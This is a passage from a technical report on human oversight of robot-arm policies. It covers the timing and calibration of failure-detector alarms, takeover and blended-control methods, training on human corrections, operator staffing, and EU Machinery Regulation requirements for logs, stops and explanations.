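As a policy improves, the same detector's alarms therefore become less likely to be correct. If an update reduces the failure rate from 10% to 2%, six out of seven alarms will be false.

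Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In the example with 100 failures, the detector classifies 890 of the 1,000 rollouts correctly, while a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 900 correctly.

If each rollout takes a minute, 170 alarms in 1,000 rollouts is about ten an hour, and someone has to respond to each one unless the robot can check and resume by itself.

### Does the alarm leave enough time?

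An alarm is useful only if someone or something can act on it before harm occurs. An activation-based alarm can come no sooner than the policy's own response, so in the running example it comes at least 76 to 576 ms after a cup starts to slip. If the overseer takes one second and braking takes 0.3 seconds, as assumed earlier, the arm stops 1.4 to 1.9 seconds after the slip begins. An automatic stop takes 0.4 to 0.9 seconds.

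In the earlier example, the arm hit a visible cup 420 ms after the computer sent the image that led to the collision. If a perfect detector had raised an alarm as soon as the prediction was ready, an automatic stop would have brought the arm to rest at about 380 ms, just before contact, but a human overseer would have been almost a second too late.

Average accuracy doesn't measure whether alarms come early enough. ROC-AUC usually uses only the highest score in each rollout, so an alarm in the last second counts as much as one in the first. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested π0.5 on six simulated tasks and measured both how well detectors ranked failures above successes and how early they caught failures. The table shows the share of failures each detector had caught by each of four points in the rollout, with thresholds that flagged 5% of successes.

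| Detector | Ranking (ROC-AUC) | By 25% | By 50% | By 75% | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 93.0 | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 92.3 | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Progress Probe | 90.9 | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| Robometer, after further training | 92.2 | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Choosing a failure detector by ROC-AUC can mean choosing one that raises alarms late. The version of SAFE with the highest ROC-AUC had the latest alarms, catching only 8% of failures by the halfway point. SAFE-LSTM had a slightly lower ROC-AUC but caught more than four times as many by then.

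The share of the rollout that has passed is still only a rough guide to whether an alarm comes in time. An alarm a quarter of the way through is too late if the glass broke before that. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes no later than the failure, but an alarm at the instant of failure leaves an overseer no time to act. For the running example, a more useful measure would count only alarms that come at least 1.3 seconds before harm, which is enough time for the person to react and the brakes to work.

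On LIBERO, SAFE flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first time step, before the arm had done much. SAFE's score probably reflected a difficult task or starting position. An alarm like this is a good reason to check the scene before letting the robot continue, but it doesn't indicate which movement to watch for.

OGAM has the opposite limitation, because it can't stop the robot in the first five seconds. Its median stopping times ranged from 5 to 12 seconds in rollouts of up to 20 seconds. Stopping then saves a lot of wasted effort, but a failing robot can do damage in the meantime. When Darwish and colleagues gave OpenVLA 87 instructions from outside the benchmark, in 13 cases it created a hazard that nobody had asked for. In three of those, it tipped over a wine bottle during a failed grasp.

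These detectors therefore suit failures that develop over several seconds, such as repeated missed grasps or work on the wrong object. The separate safety functions must still protect against fast collisions. Seligmann and colleagues also warn against relying on their detector alone for safety around people.

### Choosing a threshold and testing it on the robot

A threshold from a paper won't fit another robot, because scores change with the policy, cameras, tasks and execution horizon. Engineers have to set their own, and can do so as follows:

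1. **Decide what an alarm will do.** If it only pauses the arm for a second while a slower model checks the video, false alarms cost little and the threshold can be low. If it ends the task or calls someone from another room, fewer false alarms are acceptable.
2. **Record normal work.** Run the robot with its final software, cameras and settings, and save the detector's score without acting on it. An overseer should still watch and stop the robot when necessary. Afterwards, label each rollout as a success or failure. For each failure, mark when a person should have stepped in and when any harm occurred.
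3. **Keep calibration and test data apart.** Use some rollouts to set the threshold and others to test it. Split the data by whole rollouts, and leave a few tasks out of the training and calibration data to see what happens when the robot gets an unfamiliar instruction.
4. **Compare thresholds by what their errors cost.** For each candidate, count the false alarms and the failures without a timely alarm.
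5. **Test the complete chain on the arm.** Use soft objects and low speed, and keep people out of reach. Cause failures on purpose, for example by pulling the object away as the gripper closes. Measure the time from the event to the alarm and from the alarm to a standstill.

Suppose threshold A gives a timely alarm for 80% of failures and flags 10% of successes, while threshold B gives a timely alarm for 90% of failures but flags 25% of successes. In 1,000 rollouts with 100 failures, A misses 20 failures and raises 90 false alarms, while B misses 10 and raises 225. Choosing B prevents ten missed failures but adds 135 false alarms, so B is better if one missed failure is worse than 13.5 false alarms. That is more likely for a robot handling glassware than for one folding towels, where it is unlikely.

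A test with few failures gives only a rough estimate of how well the detector works. If the detector gives a timely alarm in 40 of 50 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At a failure rate of 10%, collecting 50 failures takes about 500 rollouts. Engineers can cause more failures by adding clutter or moving objects, but they should report these separately because staged failures may be easier to detect than ordinary ones. They should also use the failure rate from normal work in the formula above.

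Calibrating a conformal threshold to a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 19 successful rollouts, and it is safer to use many more. The guarantee holds on average across calibration sets, so a site with a small set may get a threshold that produces more false alarms than the limit allows. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm limit in only 57–71% of runs even on familiar tasks.

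After deployment, engineers should keep counting false alarms. If the limit is 10% and the detector flags 20 of the next 100 successful rollouts, the new rollouts probably no longer resemble the calibration set. The detector may be missing more failures too, but those are harder to count because they trigger no alarm. Engineers should therefore regularly review a random sample of rollouts without alarms. They should also repeat the calibration and tests after every policy update.

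## Taking over from the policy and handing control back

When an alarm sounds or an overseer notices a mistake, someone has to change what the arm is doing without causing an accident. They can pause the arm, correct the policy in words, blend their own commands with the policy's, or take over completely by remote control.

### How much control to take

Pausing takes the least skill. The arm holds its position while someone looks at the camera images and decides what to do. A pause runs in ordinary control software, so it doesn't replace the emergency stop. The arm can also stop in a bad position, for example while holding a full pan over a stove.

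When a person corrects the robot in words, the policy still controls all the movement. A short remark can save a failing attempt, as in the experiments by Zawalski and colleagues. Words work well when the robot has chosen the wrong object or skipped a step, but badly when the gripper is two centimetres too far left. They are also slow. Saying "Put the bottle down" takes about a second, and the policy in the running example may need another 576 ms to react.

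In blended control, or shared autonomy, the person uses a joystick while the policy keeps running, and the arm follows a mixture of their commands. In full remote control, or teleoperation, the person controls every movement.

| Form of intervention | What the person supplies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | One signal | The arm waits in an unsafe position |
| Words | A new instruction or subtask | The policy misunderstands, or reacts too late |
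| Blending | A push in the right direction | The two commands cancel each other out |
| Full remote control | Every movement | The person lacks the view, the skill or the connection |

### Blending a person's commands with the policy's

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested blended control with π0.5. At every control step, their software computes

a = α · a_policy + (1 − α) · a_person.

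Each command a contains six numbers, three for moving the hand and three for rotating it. The policy has full control when α is 1, and the person has full control when α is 0. The researchers compared three rules for choosing α while the person is giving input:

- Takeover: α = 0.
- Equal blending: α = 0.5.
- Cosine blending: α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. The policy gets more control the more closely the directions agree.

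The table applies these rules to three simple cases.

| Policy's command | Person's command | Takeover | Equal blending | Cosine blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm right | 10 mm left | 10 mm left | No movement | 9.95 mm left |
| 10 mm right | 2 mm right | 2 mm right | 6 mm right | 9.98 mm right |
| 10 mm right | None | 10 mm right | 10 mm right | 10 mm right |

Equal blending can end in a stalemate. Cosine blending avoids that, but an operator who tries to slow the arm without changing its direction has almost no effect. Under all three rules, the policy regains full control as soon as the operator lets go of the joystick, so the operator can't stop the arm by doing nothing.

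The gripper follows a separate rule. It takes the larger of the person's and the policy's gripper commands, so it closes if either command is to close. This prevents an accidental drop during a correction, but the person can't open the gripper while the policy is holding it shut. A robot that might grip someone's finger therefore needs a separate release button.

Zhou and colleagues ran their main comparison on ten tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that moves objects around or changes the goal.

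| Who controls the arm | Success | Average time | Share of time with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | 0% |
| Equal blending | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Takeover | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
| Cosine blending | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |
| Full remote control | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |

A small amount of human help improved performance a lot, probably because π0.5 could still grasp and place objects once someone had directed it to the right one. The differences between the three rules are harder to interpret, because the operator used a gamepad for cosine blending and a keyboard for the other two.

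The advantage was smaller on a physical Franka arm. In 20 attempts per task, π0.5 alone moved a marker off a plate 50% of the time, closed a drawer 25% of the time and opened a cabinet 5% of the time. Cosine blending succeeded in 100%, 100% and 95% of attempts at these tasks, and equal blending in 100%, 80% and 100%. Full remote control succeeded every time. Compared with full remote control, blending reduced human input by only 30–50% and saved time on just one of the three tasks. A real arm is much easier to steer than a simulated one because someone standing beside it can judge depth directly.

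Only two people operated the robots in the study, and each benchmark had a single operator, so other people might do better or worse. Zhou and colleagues also warn that blending can fail when the policy is confidently wrong, since α doesn't depend on whether the policy's movement is safe.

### A takeover, step by step

Suppose the arm in the running example is pushing a glass towards the edge of a table, and a remote operator decides to take full control.

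1. The operator presses a button or, if both hands are busy, a foot pedal. One press has to be enough. The log records who pressed it and when.
2. The controller discards the queue. More than 40 commands may remain from the current chunk, or almost a second of movement. It also has to reject any prediction under way. If the computer sent an image 50 ms before the takeover, the resulting chunk arrives 26 ms after it, and the arm must not execute it.
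3. The software matches the operator's controller to the arm's current pose, so that the arm doesn't jump.
4. The operator steers. The limits on speed and force stay active, because people make mistakes too. Zhou and colleagues capped the speed at about 0.2 m/s.
5. The operator signals that the policy can continue. The arm holds still while the computer takes new images and waits for a new chunk, which adds a pause of about 76 ms.

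Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexHiL*, describe a simple way to do the matching. Their operator holds a cube with printed markers, and a camera tracks its position and orientation. At the moment of takeover, the software stores the pose of the robot's hand, T₀, and the pose of the cube, M₀. From then on, the target for the robot's hand is

T = T₀ C⁻¹ M₀⁻¹ M C,

where M is the cube's present pose and C is a fixed conversion between the cube's coordinates and the robot's. If the cube hasn't moved, M equals M₀, everything after T₀ cancels out and the hand stays where it is. The operator can therefore start from any comfortable position.

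Returning control safely takes more than fresh images, because other software may still hold information from before the takeover. Real-time chunking, for instance, must restart without the discarded commands. A failure detector that adds up its scores, as one version of SAFE does, would raise the same alarm again unless someone resets the total. The current subtask may also be out of date. If the operator has already put the glass in the sink and the subtask is still "pick up the glass", the arm may take it out again.

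### Why a robot hand can jump

Matching is harder for a robot hand with many joints. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with two arms whose hands each have 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). The operator wears gloves that measure finger positions, and ordinary teleoperation software makes the robot's fingers copy them.

Suppose the robot is gripping an electric drill while the operator's hand is open. When the operator takes over, the software makes the robot's hand copy the operator's, so it opens and drops the drill. Li and colleagues call this a gesture jump.

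Their remedy is to copy only how the operator's fingers have moved since the takeover. If v is the vector from the wrist to a fingertip and t₀ is the moment of takeover, the software looks for joint angles that make

v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) ≈ v_person(t) − v_person(t₀),

after adjusting for the different sizes of the hands. It also tries to keep the thumb and fingertips aligned for pinching, stop parts of the hand from colliding and avoid sudden joint movements. An operator who doesn't move leaves the robot's grip unchanged.

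For the arms, the method offers a "copilot" mode in which the policy keeps control and the person adds small corrections:

p_target = p_policy + g · v_wrist · Δt

Here p is the position of the robot's hand, v_wrist is the speed of the operator's wrist, Δt is the time step and g sets the strength of the correction. The correction fades when the wrist stops moving, so the operator doesn't have to return to a neutral position. In the other mode, full takeover, the operator's commands dominate.

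To test for jumps, an operator got a stable grip on a drill or a bread clip, let the policy run and took over three times per trial. Over ten trials per task, direct switching frequently made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger. The new method reduced the average jump by 99.8% for the bread clip and about 99% for the drill, and the robot kept its grip in nearly every trial. The operator's actions after a smooth takeover caused the one failure with the bread clip.

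A second test measured how well people could work once they had control. When picking up and placing small parts, operators took 42.8 seconds with the new method and 52.9 with ordinary teleoperation, and over ten trials failed grasps fell from eight to one. But they pressed the drill's trigger in only 8 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 for ordinary teleoperation. Li and colleagues explain that the new finger mapping takes some getting used to, especially without a sense of touch. With only ten trials, the difference could also be due to chance. Installers should still let operators practise the exact movements they'll need in an emergency.

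### Lost connections and intruders

If the connection fails while the policy is in control, the remote overseer can neither see the robot nor stop it. At sites that rely on this overseer, the robot should pause until the connection returns.

Losing the connection during a takeover can be worse. Under Zhou and colleagues' rules, the policy has full control when the operator gives no input. If the controller treats a dead connection the same way, the policy may resume pushing the glass that the operator was trying to save. In a safer design, the operator holds down a switch that sends a continuous signal, and the arm stops when the signal ends. Without such a stop, how far the arm moves depends on the type of command it last received. If the controller keeps applying a speed command of 0.2 m/s, the arm moves another 20 cm every second, whereas after a position command it stops when it reaches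 that position.

Old commands can also arrive after the connection returns. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by Chao Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes this problem in a fleet of 96 robots whose policy runs in a distant data centre. If a robot's control program crashes and restarts, it may receive a movement that the policy computed from an image taken before the crash. The system labels each request with the identity of the program that sent it, and the new program discards replies meant for the old one. It makes sense to take the same precaution with human commands, dropping joystick movements that the network has delayed instead of replaying them in a burst.

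Such labels protect against accidents, but an intruder could forge them. Anyone who breaks into the remote channel can see inside a home or factory and move the arm, so the system should encrypt the connection and verify the identities of both the operator and the robot. It should let only one person steer at a time and end each session automatically. Steering should require separate permission from watching, but anyone allowed to watch should also be able to pause the robot, since an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. No remote account should be able to switch off the safety functions. People near the robot need a clear sign that someone is steering it remotely, and a way to end the session themselves.

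### Turning corrections into training data

Each takeover leaves a record of what a person did in a situation that the policy couldn't handle, and engineers can use this record to improve the policy. Ordinary demonstrations are less useful for this because skilled people rarely make the policy's mistakes. A small error puts the policy in a position that wasn't in its training data, where it's likely to make a bigger error.

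DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this by having an expert supply the right action for situations that the policy itself has reached. In its successor, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert decides when to take full control and when to give it back. Engineers add the corrections to the training data, retrain the policy and run it again to collect more.

The fleet researchers used HG-DAgger to train π0 on five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. They trained only on chunks in which a person had supplied every command. If m(t) is 1 when a person controls the robot at time t and 0 otherwise, a chunk of H commands qualifies if

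m(t) × m(t+1) × … × m(t+H−1) = 1.

With H = 30 at 30 commands a second, this means one second of human control. They also left out the beginning of every takeover, because people often hesitate or move abruptly as they take control. Average success rose from 36.3% after ordinary demonstrations to 81.0%.

Adding robots didn't always improve success. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet supplied more corrections, but success levelled off on two of the harder tasks and fell on a third. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that people's limited capacity to monitor and correct so many robots may be one reason, although changes in the collected data could also explain it.

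How a person intervenes affects the value of the data. In the *Hand-in-the-Loop* experiments, Li and colleagues added one hour of new data to a 20-hour dataset and retrained the policy. An hour of corrections improved the policy more than an hour of ordinary demonstrations, and copilot corrections generally worked best, probably because the policy remains in control during them and the data stay close to situations it will encounter again. Each policy had only ten attempts per task, so the ranking of the two correction modes is uncertain.

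### Why late corrections teach the wrong lesson

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) give the example of a vehicle that drifts off its path. If the supervisor takes over just before the vehicle hits a tree, the policy learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. A late correction could similarly teach a robot arm to catch a tipping glass without making it any less likely to knock the glass over.

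Researchers measured how delays in intervening affect HG-DAgger, using a simulated humanoid and datasets of equal size. A program triggered the interventions so that the researchers could control the delay precisely. With long delays, the trained policy's average score was 20% lower than with short ones, and its attempts ended early about three times as often.

They then tried to learn from the delays. After each intervention, the supervisor rates how late it came on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened. The software compares stretches of driving that led to an intervention with stretches that didn't, and learns a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. The policy then trains on

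loss = c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖² + a term that keeps the network's parameters small,

where π(s) is the policy's action and a* is the expert's. The second term applies only where an expert supplied an action, but the first also applies to the moments before the takeover, when the policy was making its mistake.

With human supervisors on a simulated highway, the method reduced the share of drives that ended in a crash or off the road from 85% to 34%. At a simulated intersection, that share fell only from 45% to 40%, and the policy completed the task no more often. Nobody has shown that the method works on a physical robot arm, but the ratings are easy to collect. A site that keeps detailed logs could also measure the delay from the first visible mistake to the takeover.

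*Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) deals with late corrections by storing the robot's states over the past three seconds. When something goes wrong, the operator presses a button to return the robot to an earlier pose, then demonstrates the step again from there. After several rounds on four tasks, such as assembling a sandwich and plugging in a connector, the average score was 0.93, compared with 0.38 for policies trained on ordinary demonstrations. The scores include partial credit, and each comes from only ten trials.

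Rewinding moves the robot back but doesn't undo changes to its surroundings. It works when a slice of ham has landed in the wrong place, but not when coffee has spilled. The robot could also hit something on the way back that wasn't there three seconds earlier.

### Which parts of a corrected attempt to keep

A rollout with a takeover contains the policy's mistake, the person's correction and whatever the policy did afterwards. If the whole rollout goes into the training data as a success, the policy may learn to repeat the mistake.

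In DexHiL, Han and colleagues keep only the part from the last takeover to the end of the task. They also give corrections more weight, because there are few of them. The weight of a category of data is

w = desired share / actual share,

and they set the desired share of corrections to one half. If corrections make up 10% of the data, each counts five times as much as it otherwise would, and everything else counts 0.56 times.

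The table shows how often their robot succeeded in 20 attempts after three rounds of training. All methods used the same number of recordings.

| Training data | Pulling out a tissue | Grasping a soft toy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 2 | 0 |
| More ordinary demonstrations | 15 | 7 |
| Corrections without extra weight | 16 | 4 |
| Corrections with extra weight | 19 | 13 |

Without the extra weight, corrections were little or no better than ordinary demonstrations, but they took less work. A correction lasted about three seconds, compared with about ten for a demonstration. By the third round, human work totaled 13 minutes, including the initial demonstrations, compared with 20 minutes when all the data came from demonstrations.

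Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, make fuller use of the same recordings. Their method, HABC, divides each rollout by who was in control. Only the policy's actions after the last takeover count towards its record of success or failure. The person's actions serve as a demonstration, and the policy's earlier actions receive no credit if the person rescued the attempt.

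HABC then estimates two things for each moment: the probability p that the policy will succeed, and the number of steps still needed. A training example from a successful part of a rollout gets the weight

g = 1 + tanh[(1 − p) · A_v + p · A_e],

where A_v measures how much the action improved the chance of success, and A_e measures whether it saved time. When success is doubtful, the weight depends mainly on A_v. When success is likely, it depends mainly on A_e. For example, suppose p is 0.9 and the chance of success stays the same. An action that brings the robot two steps closer to the goal has A_e = 1 and a weight of 1.72. An action that makes no progress has A_e = −1 and a weight of 0.28, so it counts only a sixth as much.

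The researchers tested this on three two-armed tasks with soft objects: zipping up a pencil pouch, putting a bottle in a paper bag and filling a drawstring bag. With extended training, success rates rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to a best of 92%, 88% and 38%. In a fairer comparison, where every method had the same amount of new training, HABC reached 60%, 78% and 22%. Training on an equal mix of demonstrations and corrections made the policy worse than before on two of the three tasks.

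After the HG-DAgger stage, the fleet researchers stopped using new corrections, let the robots work alone and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. For each failure, the software took about three seconds of images and joint readings from shortly before the end, searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet, and trained the policy more heavily on what those robots did next. Average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The method needs plenty of successful examples, and with only eight robots it made the policy worse on two tasks.

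### A better policy and prevented harm

Nearly all of these training studies measure how well the policy works by itself after people have corrected it. In the fleet study, for instance, nobody intervened during the 120 test attempts per task. The results are good evidence that corrections can reduce future failures, but they don't show whether the person watching the robot prevented an accident, because a correction made after a glass has broken could still be useful training data.

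The SAPS experiments come closer, because they measure success while a person is helping. But their failures were unfinished tasks, not injuries or damage.

To find out whether supervision prevents harm, researchers could run the same policy with and without an overseer and count harmful events. That would take a long time if harm is rare. Suppose an unsupervised robot causes damage in one in 1,000 rollouts, and supervision halves that rate. The researchers would need about 47,000 rollouts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Staging dangerous situations with soft objects would be much faster, though the overseers shouldn't know when to expect them.

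A person who takes over may also fail to finish the job. Across the five tasks in the fleet study, six human teleoperators succeeded about 81% of the time, 16.7 percentage points below the final policy's success rate. They succeeded in 75% of attempts at packing the phone. They performed whole tasks rather than taking over partway through, so the comparison isn't exact, but a site should measure how often its own operators succeed after a takeover.

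### How many robots one person can supervise

If an overseer has to watch continuously, each robot needs almost one person. Companies can use fewer overseers by having the robots call for help. In Genie Centurion, a separate vision-language model called Task Sentinel checks whether each step is complete. If a step takes longer than its time limit, the robot waits for an operator. Wang and colleagues chose this method because completion is easier to recognise than the exact moment of failure. However, a robot that spills something early in a step may not call for help until the time limit has passed.

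ThriftyDAgger makes the robot ask for help in unfamiliar or risky situations, within a budget for human help. The budget is useful for planning staffing, but a tight one probably also means that the robot asks less often when it needs help.

The number of calls determines how long a robot has to wait. Suppose each robot calls six times an hour and each call takes the operator 90 seconds on average. In the simplest model, calls arrive at random, their lengths vary randomly and one operator answers them in order. If N is the number of robots, c the calls per robot per hour and s the average length of a call in hours, then

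share of time the operator is busy: ρ = N · c · s

average wait: W = s · ρ / (1 − ρ).

For three robots, ρ = 3 × 6 × 0.025 = 0.45, and the average wait is 1.5 × 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 1.2 minutes. The last column of the table uses a more realistic model, in which a robot that is waiting or receiving help makes no further calls.

| Robots | Operator busy, simple model | Average wait, simple model | Calls that wait over 5 minutes, simple model | Average wait, waiting robots make no calls |
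|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 min | 3% | 0.2 min |
| 3 | 45% | 1.2 min | 7% | 0.4 min |
| 4 | 60% | 2.3 min | 16% | 0.7 min |
| 5 | 75% | 4.5 min | 33% | 1.1 min |
| 6 | 90% | 13.5 min | 64% | 1.5 min |

The simple model is too pessimistic about a small group of robots, but both models assume that each robot needs help independently of the others. If a lamp fails or a software update introduces a fault, all of them may call at once, and with 90-second calls the fifth robot waits about six minutes. Even the shorter waits the models predict are far too long for a robot that needs help immediately. Each robot must therefore be able to reach a safe waiting position on its own, for example by setting down what it's holding and moving its arm away from people. If it can't, assigning more robots to the same operator is unsafe, however short the average wait.

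False alarms also take up the operator's time. If each robot raises about ten alarms an hour, as in the earlier example, and each alarm takes 90 seconds to handle, three robots would keep an operator busy 75% of the time, and four would take up all of it. While the operator is helping one robot, nobody is watching the others, so any failure their detectors miss will go unnoticed.

In research they published in 2026, AgiBot, ByteDance and ACE Robotics describe remote operators mainly as a source of training data. These accounts are self-reported, and the companies benefit if their robots appear to need little help. In the final stage of the 96-robot study, which AgiBot co-authored, people no longer supplied corrections, but the robots still depended on human labour because people judged every attempt and reset the scene. Packing a phone takes a robot two to three minutes, so 96 robots working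 without a break would finish 32 to 48 attempts a minute, each of which needs a label and a reset. Local faults occurred every 22 minutes on average across the fleet, or about once every 35 hours per robot, and people had to repair any broken hardware.

### Experience and attention

Experienced supervisors may wait longer before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels, in which it eventually got stuck. They could intervene once in each of four missions by giving the robot a new destination. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts, who tended to give the robot time to solve the problem itself.

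Operators who have seen a policy recover many times may become just as patient, so their training should include situations where they must not wait. The size of this effect for a robot arm can't be estimated from the study, which involved only five experts and a different kind of robot. Participants could also intervene only once per mission, so some may have waited to save their one intervention.

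The short missions didn't test whether people stay alert through a whole shift. Zhu and colleagues' driving simulations provide some evidence of lapses, even though the human supervisors knew their job was to catch mistakes. More than once, a supervisor failed to react in time. Others saw the vehicle going wrong but waited to see whether it would recover, and some took control too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect supervisors to pay less attention as they come to trust an improving policy, but they built this assumption into their experiments rather than measuring it.

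A site can measure operators' attention directly by staging harmless failures at random times during normal shifts. For example, the robot would reach for the wrong sponge, and the log would record how long the operator took to stop it.

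## Meeting European legal requirements for records, explanations and stops

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will require anyone who puts a new robot on the market in the European Union to provide some of these logs, displays and stops. It replaces a directive from 2006. Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, most of which set an objective and leave the technical solution to the manufacturer. If the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

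A company that builds a robot for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and so does one that makes a "substantial modification" to an existing machine. For example, a factory might install a VLA policy on an old welding arm, a change the original manufacturer didn't plan for. If the new risks force the factory to add a laser scanner and change the safety controls to work with it, the factory probably takes on the manufacturer's duties. The regulation exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It also exempts some household appliances, so a robot sold only for homes might fall outside it.

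### Duties that apply to every machine

Section 1.2.1 requires a tracing log of "interventions" and of every version of the safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must cover five years from each upload and serves only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. "Intervention" probably means a change to the machine's software or hardware, rather than an overseer taking over the arm. Section 1.1.9 uses the word for such changes, whether legitimate or illegitimate, and IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission's draft guidance deals with the log in its cybersecurity chapter.

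Section 1.1.9 also requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software, which would include a new version of a VLA policy. This duty may not cover updates to a policy that runs on a provider's server, because that policy isn't installed on the machine. In that case, the customer should ask the provider to report every version change.

Section 1.2.4.3 requires the emergency stop to be a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. An overseer reacts too slowly to prevent many collisions, so a manufacturer can't rely on the emergency stop to address that risk. The stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. This wording seems to allow an arm to back away from a trapped hand.

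Under Section 1.1.6 of Annex III, manufacturers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A design that depends on someone watching a robot arm for eight hours and catching every mistake conflicts with this principle, however good the video is. Annex III also requires that a lost connection not cause a hazardous situation, which would rule out returning control to the policy if the operator's connection fails while a glass is falling.

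### Extra duties for "self-evolving" machinery

Other requirements apply only to machinery whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving" and which can work with different degrees of autonomy. Its control system must meet three conditions:

- It must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on the safety-related decision-making of software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year.
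- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

Position limits can enforce the movement space, but the task space is much harder to enforce for a policy that accepts any instruction. A manufacturer could define the task as moving tableware and block other requests, but the robot might still pick up cleaning fluid when someone asks for water. Blocking instructions also does little if the policy ignores them and acts on the scene alone, as OpenVLA-OFT mostly did in one LIBERO suite.

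Annex III doesn't define "correct" or specify how fast a correction must work. Since nobody can correct individual commands, the requirement makes sense only if it refers to a means of correction that is always available, such as a stop, a new instruction or a takeover.

Like the five-year log, the one-year record exists only to show an authority that the robot conforms to the requirements. A company shouldn't rely on this provision to justify reusing camera images for training or operator assessment.

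### Telling operators what the robot will do and why

For the same self-evolving machinery, section 1.1.6 requires manufacturers, "where relevant", to adapt the machine so that it responds appropriately to people and communicates its planned actions (for example, "what it is going to do and why") to operators in a comprehensible way. "Operators" includes people who install, clean or repair the machine, but apparently not passers-by.

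A policy without a stated plan can offer part of this. A screen can show the instruction or subtask and draw the path of the current action chunk, about a second of movement, over the video. To cover what happens after that chunk, the manufacturer can describe each permitted task in advance ("the arm carries plates from the rack to the sink"). A light or sound can warn people before the arm starts.

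Explaining why the robot moves as it does is harder. The robot can truthfully display "moving the plate because you asked for it in the sink", which gives the purpose of the task but doesn't explain why the arm goes left round a cup. A probe could add the name of the object the arm is about to grasp, if tests have shown that this signal affects the choice. A second model could write a fluent explanation from the video, but that would be a guess about what caused the action, and a wrong guess could mislead the operator at a dangerous moment.

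An authority might ask why the manufacturer didn't choose a policy that writes out its reasoning. The manufacturer could reply that the experiment by Trinh and colleagues showed such text isn't always a reliable guide to the robot's movement. An operator may therefore learn more from a tested display of the next second of movement than from an untested written plan.

### Supervising mobile robots from a distance

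Chapter 3 of Annex III covers machinery that moves around while it works, which would include a humanoid or an arm on a driving base, but not an arm bolted to a bench. "Autonomous mobile machinery" has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, such a machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both.

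Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function, which the Machinery Regulation defines as remote, non-permanent surveillance. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and an alert about any present or impending danger that requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. These rules seem to allow a supervisor to look away as long as the connection and the alerts keep working. A learned failure detector could supply some of the alerts, but those tested so far miss too many failures to be the only source.

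The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions are allowed only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or by video, and the protective devices are working. Correcting a grasp with a joystick is not one of the permitted actions. Annex III treats a person who guides a machine by remote control as a "driver", and the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. A company that wants remote takeovers for a mobile robot therefore probably needs a separate remote-control mode that meets these rules.

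### How requirements for high-risk AI move into machinery law

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has its own requirements for high-risk AI, which includes certain safety components of products. Originally, a manufacturer of machinery with such a component would have had to comply with both the AI Act and EU machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changes this. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the change as a late and long-disputed amendment.

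The new law moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products. The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. These delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, but the Commission has to finish them earlier because Parliament and the Council each have at least two months to object.

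If the Commission uses all the available time, manufacturers will work under the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months without the added AI requirements. The existing duties in Annex III apply throughout. Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show conformity. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, notes that the effect of the reform will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

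### What the delegated acts must reflect

The delegated acts must reflect the "relevant" requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section includes Article 12 on logging and Article 14 on human oversight, neither of which Regulation 2026/1744 amends.

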